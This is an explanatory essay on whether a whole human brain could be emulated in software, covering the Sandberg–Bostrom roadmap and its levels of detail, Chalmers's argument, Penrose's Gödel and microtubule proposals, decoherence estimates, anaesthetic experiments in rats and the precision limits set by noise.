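# Whether a whole brain can be simulated, and what the simulation could leave out

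## What it means to simulate a whole brain, and the argument that it can be done

Whole brain emulation is the proposed reproduction of a particular brain in software. Researchers would scan the brain's structure in fine detail, build a model from the scan and run it on a computer, where it ought to behave in essentially the same way as the original. Popular writing usually calls this "uploading". The neuroscientist Randal Koene proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, according to the introduction to his interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A workshop at Oxford in May 2007 led to the first long technical treatment, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which covers the scanning, image analysis and computing the project would need and the assumptions it depends on. Later authors still take their definitions from that document, which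 people in the field call the roadmap.

Some models now cover nearly all the neurons of a worm, a larval zebrafish or a fruit fly. Schons, who led a large 2025 survey of the field, judges in its lay companion, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, that none of these models is fully biologically accurate.

The argument that a human brain could one day run on a computer rests on two points. First, the brain is a physical organ, and nothing in it seems to follow rules that a computer cannot reproduce. Second, much of what a brain cell does only keeps the cell alive, such as burning sugar, replacing worn-out proteins and removing waste, and a computer model doesn't need to do any of this. If both points hold, a model could represent the brain cell by cell, skip most of the chemistry and still do what the brain does. The argument concerns function and behaviour; it does not address whether the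 model would be conscious.

### The parts of a brain

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It receives signals mostly through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along a long fibre called the axon. It holds a voltage across its outer membrane by keeping charged atoms (ions) at different concentrations inside and outside, with more potassium inside and more sodium outside. These differences are called ion gradients, and protein pumps in the membrane use a good deal of energy to maintain them. Ion channels, also proteins, are pores that open and close, many of them in response to the voltage, and let ions flow down their gradients. When enough sodium channels open together, the voltage shoots up and drops back within a millisecond or two. Most neurons signal with these pulses, which are called spikes.

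A spike travels along the axon to the synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. There it usually triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to spike. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and neuropeptides (short protein-like molecules), tend to act more slowly and more widely, changing the responses of many cells at once. Synapses also strengthen or weaken with activity, a process called plasticity, through which a brain learns. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, surround the neurons. They insulate axons, remove used chemicals and supply nutrients. One kind, astrocytes, may also take part in signalling.

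A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. An adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and a human has about 86 billion. These counts come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website of the survey that Schons led (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

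### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation from emulation, though in everyday speech simulating a brain can mean imitating it in any way. In their terms, a simulation reproduces some of a system's properties, such as its outputs, by any internal means. An emulation reproduces the outputs by going through the same internal causal steps as the original, at some stated level of detail.

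They also give a formal version. Let the brain be a system S with a state x(t), meaning everything about it that matters at time t. A rule f takes the present state and the inputs I and gives the state one step later. A second rule g turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

For a single neuron, x might hold the voltage and the share of ion channels that are open, I the signals arriving at its synapses, and O the spikes it sends. The computer model is a second system T, with state X and rules F and G. T simulates S if it gives the same outputs, to within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. T emulates S if it also satisfies F = f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The relabelling lets a computer store a voltage as a string of bits. Requiring F = f rules out a model that gives the right outputs only because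 its designer chose a clever G.

The strict version requires the states of the two systems to stay close throughout, which is more than one would expect of a mere simulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) drop that condition in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and require a simulation only to match outputs. The strict version also excludes chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. For such systems, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the model does is something the original might have done.

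Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Better training would not give the model this ability, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

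Every emulation reproduces a system at some level of detail. Software that emulates an old computer reproduces the bits in its memory and the operations of its processor, but ignores the currents in its transistors because they make no difference to what the programs do. Reproducing an effect on an analogue video signal, however, may require a detailed model of the electronics. The "relevant properties", as Sandberg and Bostrom call them, therefore depend on what the copy is for, and nobody yet knows the full list for the brain.

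### Eleven levels of detail

The roadmap sorts possible models into eleven levels, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala brought to the workshop. From level 4 downwards, each level keeps what the level above it represents and adds something.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing, as in classic AI programs |
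| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions as working units, joined by wiring common to the species |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Neurons or groups of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages within parts of each cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
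| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger assemblies |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those assemblies sit, and the cell's internal geometry |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

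Models further down the table require less understanding of brain function but more data. A model at level 1 or 2 needs little computing power but a deep understanding of what each brain region does, which neuroscientists do not have. A model at level 10 relies on well-understood mechanics but needs an enormous quantity of simple data about where the molecules are. The middle levels appeal to modellers because they require a moderate amount of both understanding and data.

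An informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop put the level needed for whole brain emulation at 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, though a mature emulation could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to an individual's brain requires at least level 4, and that capturing everything ion channels and proteins contribute to its computing probably requires level 6 or finer. The poll is weak evidence because it recorded the hunches of a small group who were already interested enough in the idea to attend. The roadmap's acknowledgements list thirteen workshop participants, including philosophers and an economist.

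In later work, Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details an emulation needs as a central unresolved question. Koene, who attended the workshop, told MIRI his hunch ("strictly a hunch!") was that most of the data would be collected at one level, and modellers would go deeper where local processes require it.

### What would count as success

Detail and success are separate scales. A model could track every protein and still do nothing a brain does, if its builders had set its parameters wrongly. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore grade the results as well:

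- Level 1a is a parts list, an inventory of the kinds of object at some size scale and how they interact. Level 1b is a complete three-dimensional scan of a brain.
- Level 2 is a brain database, which combines the two and says which part sits where.
- Level 3 is a functional brain emulation: the model runs, and produces basic activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep.
- Level 4 is a species-generic emulation, with the full range of behaviour and learning that members of the species share.
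- Level 5 is an individual emulation. Its activity resembles that of one particular brain more than that of any other, and it keeps most of that brain's memories and skills.

For an animal, the test at level 5 is whether someone who knew the animal could recognise it in the simulation. A sixth level covers filling a human social role, having a mind and being the same person as the original. The roadmap mostly leaves this level aside because it is too poorly understood.

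The 2025 survey sets out the least a model must have to count as a brain emulation. The website of Zanichelli and colleagues defines a "minimal brain emulation" as one that covers approximately all the neurons, takes its wiring from an accurate synapse-level connectome, distinguishes cell types and runs on the timescale of spikes. It must use at least point neurons, which are model neurons without shape that sum their inputs and fire at a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is low, and that meeting it makes a model a candidate but does not show that the model is faithful. The list does not mention plasticity, neuromodulators, glia or a body, so a minimal brain emulation could be unable to learn, and would then fall short of the roadmap's level 4. Schons's stricter "biologically faithful" emulation adds all four missing items and replaces point neurons with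 compartment models, which divide each neuron into segments with their own voltages and channels.

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company Eon Systems said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The model covers over 125,000 neurons, or roughly 90 per cent of those in the fly's brain. Whether that counts as a "whole brain" depends on the definition. One edition of the 2025 survey requires 90 per cent of the neurons and another requires 95, so Eon's model is close to the first threshold and apparently short of the second. Neither threshold measures whether the model does what a fly's brain does. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the survey, holds equity in Eon, and the company's brain model builds on his earlier work.

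### Two meanings of reproducible structure

People who think brains can be simulated often say that the brain has a reproducible structure. This can mean either that a model can copy the structure or that the structure recurs across individuals. Biologists call the degree of recurrence stereotypy.

Whether a feature is unique to one person is independent of how hard it is to copy. A fingerprint, for example, is unique but easy to copy. Even if every human brain had completely different wiring, a good enough scan could still record one brain's wiring, and a model could include it. A feature found in every brain might still be hard to capture, for instance because it disappears when the tissue is preserved.

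Each property helps with a different half of the job. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the problem into functionalization, which means working out how the components behave in general, and scanning the particular brain to be emulated, and both are needed. Recurrence helps with the general model, because if the same cell type turns up in every fly, researchers can measure its electrical behaviour in one fly and apply the result to another. The scan requires copying. A species-generic emulation, level 4 in the roadmap, can rely heavily on recurrence and might even average over several animals. An individual emulation, level 5, cannot, because what an animal has learned lies in how its brain differs from others. An argument that brains are alike therefore supports level 4 much more than level 5.

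### Chalmers's argument and the roadmap's assumptions

The best-known philosophical statement of the case is in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). Its premises are that the human brain is a machine, that we will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long (meaning within centuries), and that if we emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence of at least human level. The conclusion is that such intelligence will exist before long, unless something like a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it.

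Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in a law-governed way. Every other organ appears to be a machine, and he sees no reason to exempt the brain. He argues that we will be able to emulate the brain because a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and any machine can be emulated by simulating its microphysics. He adds that science keeps getting better at modelling biological machines and shows no sign of reaching a limit. His last premise, that an emulated brain would be intelligent, is close to true by definition because he judges intelligence by behaviour alone.

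That stipulation lets him set aside John Searle and Ned Block, who argued that a perfect behavioural copy might still lack understanding or a mind. Other critics deny that a computer could produce the behaviour at all. J. R. Lucas based his argument on Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic, Roger Penrose appealed to quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that human thought does not consist of following symbolic rules. Chalmers answers that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses exotic quantum processes, engineers could build a device that uses them too.

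The answer is enough for his conclusion, which is about artificial intelligence in general. Someone who claims that an ordinary computer can reproduce a brain can't rely on it and has to answer Penrose's argument directly. The appeal to microphysics is similarly limited. It supports emulation at the bottom of the roadmap's table, where every molecule has a position, but the demands there are so great that Sandberg and Bostrom doubt whether level 11 is feasible at all. The appeal gives no reason to think that a model of cells would be enough.

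The roadmap is more explicit about what has to be true. It treats physicalism, the view that everything depends on the physical, as convenient but not strictly necessary, and lists six working assumptions:

- Computability: an ordinary step-by-step procedure can work out the brain's activity, or else the parts it cannot work out have no effect on behaviour.
- Non-organicism: modellers need to understand the components and their interactions, and can do without a theory of the whole.
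- Scale separation: at some level between atoms and the whole brain, a model can ignore everything smaller.
- Component tractability: researchers can understand the components at that level well enough to simulate them accurately.
- Simulation tractability: a computer that someone could actually build can run the result.
- Brain-centredness: accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some parts of the body, and not the whole body.

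Koene went through the list for MIRI and accepted most of it. He gave scale separation a "yes-ish" and found brain-centredness an odd assumption, since the modeller chooses how much of the body to include. His more serious complaint was that the document as a whole concentrates on acquiring structure and does not explicitly address system identification, the problem of working out what function an unknown component carries out by studying its input and output signals. This omission matters because even a perfect scan of a synapse does not show how strongly the synapse acts.

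### The argument in five premises

With these pieces in place, the argument for reproducing a brain at the level of its cells comes to this:

1. The brain follows only rules that a computer can reproduce, and researchers can copy its state closely enough.
2. Cells and synapses are a fine enough level of detail.
3. Researchers can read what a model needs at that level from brain tissue.
4. A model can drop the processes that only keep cells alive, or put constants in their place.
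5. The computation is affordable.

This argument claims more than the roadmap's. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that some workable level exists, while premise 2 names it. Premise 2 is open to doubt because brain function depends on activity at every scale from molecules to the whole organism, and Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019), in *The Scientific Case for Brain Simulations*, point out that these scales are closely connected, unlike those in a canister of gas. Premise 3 also goes further than component tractability, since reading the strength of a particular synapse from a slice of dead tissue takes more than knowing how that type of synapse behaves.

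The roadmap does not list premise 4 separately. The premise follows if a level 4 model is good enough, since nothing at that level represents metabolism. A level 6 model, however, has to track the concentrations of metabolites. The workshop's range of levels 4 to 6 includes both kinds of model, so its poll cannot count as support for leaving metabolism out.

The consequences would also differ depending on which premise failed. If behaviour depended on a brain process that no computer can reproduce, ordinary computers could not simulate a whole brain. If cells proved too coarse, a modeller could move down the table to a finer level, which would require much more data and computing. If tissue does not reveal how a component behaves, recordings from living brains might supply some of the missing information. And if some piece of cellular upkeep turns out to shape the signals, adding one equation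 per cell may be enough to account for it. Ion pumps are an obvious candidate, because every spike draws on the gradients they maintain.

Emulation could be possible in principle but infeasible in practice if it required too much computation. Sandberg and Bostrom base their case for possibility in principle on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory) can compute any function that a physical system computes. They add that the thesis, even if true, does not show that the computation is feasible. Chalmers's second premise is that we will have the capacity to emulate the brain "before long", but the microphysical part of his support for it concerns only what is possible in principle. His only support for "before long" is his observation that science keeps making progress.

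Forecasts about what can be done in practice have recently become more confident. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) describes human brain emulation as a matter of "when, not if", probably a few decades off, and cites an estimate of three to eight years for a full emulation of a zebrafish or fruit fly brain. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, expects a human brain on a computer within decades, and thinks the main obstacle is getting enough biological data to set the models' parameters, more than computing power. Both draw on the 2025 survey, whose authors include people who build these models for a living, so the two forecasts are not independent. Both also assume that connectomes and recordings, once collected, will contain what a model needs.

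## Whether the brain follows any rule that a computer cannot reproduce

Some rules are precise, but no computer can carry them out. The best-known example, which Alan Turing gave in 1936, is the rule that says whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. There is always a definite answer, but Turing proved that no single program can give the correct one in every case. Mathematicians call such a rule uncomputable. If behaviour depends on an uncomputable process in the brain, the first premise of the argument fails, and faster computers would not help.

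### The Church–Turing thesis and its physical version

The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following a fixed procedure with pencil, paper and unlimited time. Logicians accept it largely because every serious attempt to define "procedure" has led to the same set of functions. Sandberg and Bostrom state the thesis as the claim that a Turing machine can emulate any other Turing machine, but that is a theorem Turing proved about universal machines. The theorem explains why one computer can run another's software.

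The physical Church–Turing thesis applies to brains because it covers every function that any physical system computes. The thesis about procedures does not settle anything about brains, since a brain does not work through written instructions. The physical thesis is a claim about nature, and a single counterexample would refute it. But the argument about brains requires it to hold only for brains, so it would not be affected if some exotic object elsewhere in the universe did something uncomputable.

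### The case that the brain is computable

The positive case has four steps:

1. Brain tissue consists of ordinary molecules, such as water, salts, fats and proteins.
2. Physicists and chemists know the laws these molecules obey at the energies found in a living body.
3. A computer can work out the consequences of those laws to any stated accuracy.
4. Neuroscientists have found nothing in the brain that needs a further law.

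Chemical analysis gives the claim about molecules roughly as much support as any claim in biology has. The evidence for the laws is also strong, but it comes mostly from atoms, small molecules and purified materials. Nobody has calculated the behaviour of a whole living cell from quantum mechanics and compared the result with the cell. Applying the laws to a brain therefore assumes that they don't change when molecules come together to form one. This assumption is reasonable, since chemists have never found a material in which the laws change. Physicists also have no accepted theory that unites quantum mechanics with gravity, and the physicist Roger Penrose looks for his uncomputable process in that gap.

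Mathematically, a programmer can reduce the error below any chosen limit by dividing space and time into small enough steps. Quantum laws give probabilities, so the computer reproduces the distribution of possible outcomes and can pick one with a random number generator. This sets no upper limit on how long the calculation takes.

The last step rests on an absence of evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2006 review by Christof Koch and Klaus Hepp for the view that nothing in neurobiology appears to defy explanation by classical computation. How much this shows depends on how closely researchers have looked. According to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, models in computational neuroscience were usually far simpler than the systems they represented, with a few exceptions such as the small networks that control a lobster's stomach and drive swimming in the lamprey. Researchers could miss the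 subtle effects of a new law if their model was already wrong for ordinary reasons. Still, anyone who proposes such a law has to give some reason to expect it.

The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis called the brain incomputable because its most important features come from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. Koene told MIRI that he could not connect this argument to any demonstrated evidence, and asked how Nicolelis could know that interactions among billions of simulated components would not do just as well. Weather models also contain many nonlinear interactions, and they run on ordinary computers. A program can carry out the rules a system follows even when the system's behavior is impossible to forecast far ahead.

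### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose has a more specific reason, which starts from a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference that a computer could apply. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true statement about numbers, G(F), that F cannot prove. G(F) is in effect the claim that F does not prove G(F).

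The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in 1961, and Penrose developed it in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The argument runs roughly as follows:

- Suppose a computer could reproduce a mathematician's reasoning. Then some formal system F proves exactly the arithmetical statements that the mathematician could ever establish.
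- The mathematician's reasoning is consistent, so F is consistent.
- The mathematician can know this, and can therefore see that G(F) is true.
- F cannot prove G(F).

The mathematician has now established something that F cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition. Penrose infers that human understanding contains an element that no computation can reproduce.

The standard reply is that nobody knows whether human reasoners are consistent. Without that knowledge, the mathematician can establish only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove this too, so the mathematician has no advantage, as Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960. Even expert logicians can accept inconsistent axioms. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, built a system on axioms that seemed right to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

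Penrose answers that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they would accept as beyond doubt after enough reflection. But this makes it an argument about ideal mathematicians, and a brain simulation only has to reproduce actual ones. Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic that no human could ever solve. He leaned towards the first option but did not claim that his theorem proved it.

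The argument also misdescribes brain simulation. Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, but a program that simulates a brain would update voltages and synapses rather than derive theorems from axioms. The simulated person might make false or contradictory statements, and could make mistakes in arithmetic even if the program followed its rules flawlessly.

### Quantum processes in microtubules

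If understanding is uncomputable, something physical in the brain must make it so. In the 1990s, Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed a candidate process called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. They proposed that it occurs in microtubules, hollow tubes about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. Each tube's wall is made of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin, which can change shape.

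In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more states at once. Orch OR holds that tubulin molecules enter superpositions of different shapes and that many of them join into one shared quantum state, which performs a computation. A mass in two positions at once would curve space and time in two different ways, and Penrose thinks that nature cannot sustain this for long. The superposition then collapses into one state by itself, after a time

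t = ħ/E_G

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E_G is the gravitational energy involved in separating the mass from itself. More tubulin means a larger E_G and a quicker collapse. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review, give the original figures: a collapse every 25 milliseconds would need about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, a few thousand neurons' worth. In standard quantum mechanics the outcome of a collapse is random. Penrose supposes that here it is neither random nor computable, and this is how the uncomputable element would enter thought. Orch OR also identifies each collapse with a moment of conscious experience.

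This can happen only if the superposition lasts until gravity ends it. Contact with the surroundings normally destroys a superposition much sooner, a process called decoherence. If a tiny grain in a jar of water were in two places a centimetre apart, the first water molecule to hit it would carry away information about its position, ending the superposition.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how fast this would happen in a brain. He began with a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. The number N of sodium ions that cross the membrane during a spike follows from the charge needed to change the voltage:

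N = πdLf ε₀(U₁ − U₀)/(qh)

Here d and L are the diameter and length of the axon, f is the fraction of its surface without insulation, U₁ − U₀ is the change in voltage (about 0.1 volts), q is the charge of one ion, h is the thickness of the membrane and ε₀ is a constant of electromagnetism. Typical values give about a million ions, each of which would have to be both inside and outside the cell. One collision with any of them is enough to end the superposition, so its lifetime is about

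τ = 1/(N n σ v)

where n is the density of surrounding particles, σ their effective size as targets and v their speed. The answer is around 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A spike lasts some 10¹⁷ times longer, so the exact inputs hardly matter. Even if only one ion crossed the membrane, the superposition would last only about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, a travelling disturbance in the tube's electrical polarisation, in two places at once. A nearby ion would destroy that superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

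Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*. They conceded that superpositions of firing and non-firing neurons are unlikely, but said that Orch OR does not need them. They objected that Tegmark's microtubule calculation concerned a model nobody held. In Orch OR, the tubulin proteins are in superposition, and the two positions of each atomic nucleus differ only by about the width of the nucleus, some ten million times less than Tegmark had assumed. They also treated tubulin as a dipole, with positive and negative ends, instead of a net charge, and allowed for the way water weakens electric forces. These changes lengthened the calculated lifetime of the superposition to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. They estimated that it could reach 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds if a gel of the protein actin surrounds the microtubules and orders the water near them.

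| Superposition | Time before decoherence | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron firing and not firing | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ s | Tegmark |
| Kink in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ s | Tegmark |
| Shapes of tubulin | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ s | Hagan and colleagues |
| Shapes of tubulin, inside actin gel | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ s | Hagan and colleagues |

Most of the gain in lifetime comes from the smaller separation, and that choice is doubtful. Hagan and colleagues also cite an assumption by Hameroff and Penrose that a change of shape moves tubulin's mass by about a tenth of the radius of one of its two halves. This distance is roughly 0.2 nanometres, some hundred thousand times the width of an atomic nucleus. In Hagan and colleagues' formula, the lifetime is inversely proportional to the separation, so this figure would give a lifetime of less than a billionth of a second.

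Hagan and colleagues find a real weakness in Tegmark's equation, which implies that superpositions decay faster as the temperature falls. Experiments with quantum devices show the opposite. But the corrected equation has the same dependence on temperature, so this flaw cannot support the longer times either. Hagan and colleagues therefore also argue that energy from metabolism might sustain the quantum state, as a power supply sustains a laser. Theorists have long discussed one version of this idea, Fröhlich condensation, in which supplied energy makes many molecules vibrate together. The review *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) reports that critics dispute whether a strong form of it can occur in microtubules.

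In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber concluded that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but they did not accept that Tegmark had ruled out every quantum account of the brain. Henry Stapp's theory, for example, does not need long-lived superpositions. In a reply that reused Tegmark's title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), Stapp explained that he had designed his theory so that decoherence leaves intact the quantum effects it relies on. In this theory, a person's thoughts act on the brain through those effects. Whether a computer could reproduce such a brain would depend on whether the thoughts themselves follow a computable rule, and calculating decoherence times cannot settle that question.

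### Experiments with anaesthetics

Supporters of Orch OR now rely less on the calculated lifetimes of quantum states and more on anaesthesia. Anaesthetic gases are stronger the better they dissolve in oily substances, and tubulin contains small oily pockets. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, a 2025 paper sympathetic to the theory, describes these pockets as places where anaesthetics could bind and disrupt quantum states. If so, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay anaesthesia.

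Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this on eight male rats. They put each rat in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane, a common anaesthetic gas, and timed how long it took to lose the ability to right itself within 30 seconds of being turned on its back. After three to six sessions, each rat received an injection of epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain, and then had eight to eleven more sessions. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug. On average, the rats took 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex after the drug (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), and seven of the eight showed an increase. The standardised effect size was 1.9, which is very large.

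The drug sessions always came after the control sessions, which is a serious weakness in the design. Rats can become tolerant to isoflurane, and tolerance would also lengthen the times. Khan and colleagues checked for this in four rats that never received the drug. Those rats had about 16 sessions each over roughly 70 days, and by the end they too took 69 seconds longer. The rats in the main experiment had 14 sessions each over a shorter period. From pairs of sessions two days apart, the experimenters estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. They considered this estimate high because other calculations suggested no tolerance.

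However, when they left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the difference fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, and a tolerance effect of 40 seconds could account for nearly all of that range. The experiment did not include a group of rats on the same schedule with only inactive injections, which would have helped separate the two effects.

*Conscious active inference II*, a 2025 paper from the same laboratory, says that a later study in mice "dramatically confirmed" that drugs acting on microtubules interact with isoflurane. Ma and Wang say, more cautiously, that the mouse study broadly replicated and extended the rat result with different drugs. They still ask for independent laboratories to run preregistered studies large enough to detect the effect.

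Even if the effect is real, it may not require a lasting quantum state. Microtubules also carry materials around the cell, and changes in this transport could affect synapses. Khan and colleagues accept that their result may be consistent with classical theories, though they think it fits the quantum account better because that account predicted it. Isoflurane also has other known targets, including receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter.

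Experiments on purified microtubules test more directly for quantum effects. When light excites tryptophan, one of tubulin's building blocks, the energy can pass to neighbouring tryptophans. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, a 2026 paper that favours the theory, reports that the energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres in one such experiment, and that two anaesthetics cut this to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. Ma and Wang agree that ordinary hopping between molecules does not easily explain the distance. They add that most of the evidence comes from outside living brains, and that nobody has shown that living brains meet the conditions Orch OR needs. The 6.6 nanometres is also less than the length of a single tubulin pair, about 8 nanometres, whereas Orch OR needs a shared state across billions of pairs.

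### Why a quantum process can still be computable

Even clear proof of quantum computation in microtubules would not show that the brain is uncomputable, because an ordinary computer can calculate anything that standard quantum mechanics predicts. The difficulty is the amount of memory required. To describe n quantum bits (qubits) in full, an ordinary computer generally has to store 2ⁿ numbers, which is about a thousand for ten qubits and about a million billion for fifty. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain contains around 10¹⁶ microtubules. If each held one qubit and all of them formed a single quantum state, an ordinary computer would need about 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ bits of memory, more than anyone could ever build. A quantum computer might manage it, because it would store the state in its own qubits.

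A quantum computer can solve some problems much faster than an ordinary one, but it cannot compute any function that a Turing machine cannot. So if Penrose's argument from Gödel worked, it would rule out quantum computers along with ordinary ones. He therefore needs both quantum states in the brain and new physics governing their collapse.

Other quantum proposals do not require this. The physicist Matthew Fisher suggests that the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, inside small clusters of calcium and phosphate, could hold quantum states for seconds or longer and help neurons to fire together. His proposal uses standard quantum mechanics, so if it were right, the brain would be harder to simulate but still computable. It can be tested by comparing isotopes of the same element, because their nuclei can differ in their magnetic properties. Ma and Wang describe an experiment in which researchers injected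 two calcium isotopes into the brains of anaesthetised mice, one with a magnetic nucleus and one without. Both lightened the anaesthesia, with no significant difference between them, which counts against the proposal. Some studies report differences between the effects of xenon isotopes and between those of lithium isotopes, but these have other possible explanations.

### Continuous quantities and infinite precision

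Another objection doesn't depend on quantum mechanics. Digital computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, while voltages and concentrations seem to vary continuously. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that this difference can matter in principle. They studied networks of simple artificial neurons in which each connection has a numerical weight. Such a network can compute only what a Turing machine can if its weights are fractions. But when the weights can be any real numbers, with endlessly many digits, some networks can compute functions that no Turing machine can, which theorists call hypercomputation.

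The extra power comes from the weight's digits. If all possible computer programs are numbered, the binary digits of a single weight can record the answer to Turing's question for each one, with 1 for a program that eventually stops and 0 for one that runs forever. A network that can read these digits in order can look up answers that no program could work out. The uncomputable information was in the weight from the start, and the theorem does not explain how a physical network could acquire such a weight.

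The scheme fails if there is noise. If random disturbances change the weight from its twentieth digit onwards, the network can read only the first nineteen digits. These hold a short list of answers, which an ordinary program could also store. The strength of a real synapse depends on a limited number of molecules that are always in motion, so it cannot hold an endless string of digits. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore think it unlikely that any brain could reach the precision hypercomputation needs. Hagan and colleagues, who defend Orch OR, agree that the chemistry of synaptic transmission cannot be the continuous computation the objection needs, because synapses release their transmitter in discrete packets.

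How many digits a simulation does need depends on the noise. A computer that stores a signal with M bits can distinguish 2^M levels, and rounding to the nearest level adds a small error. The roadmap gives the ratio of signal to rounding error as approximately

20 log₁₀(2^M) decibels

or about 6 decibels per bit. Every 20 decibels means a factor of ten in the size of the signal relative to the error.

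- With 8 bits there are 256 levels, and the ratio is 20 × 2.408, or about 48 decibels.
- With 16 bits there are 65,536 levels, and the ratio is 20 × 4.816, or about 96 decibels.

Sandberg and Bostrom report that electrical recordings from brain tissue commonly show millivolt-scale fluctuations from firing neurons, over background noise of tens of microvolts. A signal of 1 millivolt over 10 microvolts of noise is a ratio of 100 to 1, or 40 decibels, which 8 bits can cover. A 10 millivolt signal would raise the ratio to 60 decibels, which would need more than 8 bits. With 16 bits, the rounding error would still be more than 60 times smaller than the noise. Scientific software normally uses 53 bits of precision, or about 319 decibels.

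These recordings combine the activity of many cells, so they are only a rough guide to the noise inside one neuron. Heat sets a more general limit. Random thermal motion at body temperature has an energy of about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and a model can usually ignore smaller energy differences, except in parts of the system that are isolated or change too fast for heat to disturb them. The formula also covers only the error in storing a value once. Chaos could make small errors grow as the simulation runs, but that is a separate question from computability.

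Koene gave MIRI a similar argument using the example of digital audio, which cannot copy a sound wave with infinite precision but still captures what listeners care about. He added that much of how the brain works seems to keep it predictable. Neurons fire in bursts, and groups of them carry the same signal, which makes messages between regions more reliable. These safeguards would be useless if behaviour depended on the hundredth digit of some voltage.

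### What an uncomputable rule would look like

No recording could prove by itself that the brain follows an uncomputable rule, so any evidence would have to be indirect. Every recording is finite, and a program can be written to reproduce any finite list of inputs and outputs, if only by storing the list.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a clear case of a mental ability no Turing machine could have could be a sign that the brain follows a rule a computer cannot reproduce. A person who could always tell whether a program stops, even when the programs were chosen to defeat every known method, would be a strong candidate. Nobody has shown such an ability. For example, a few lines of code can search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and for more than 250 years no mathematician could say whether that search would ever end.

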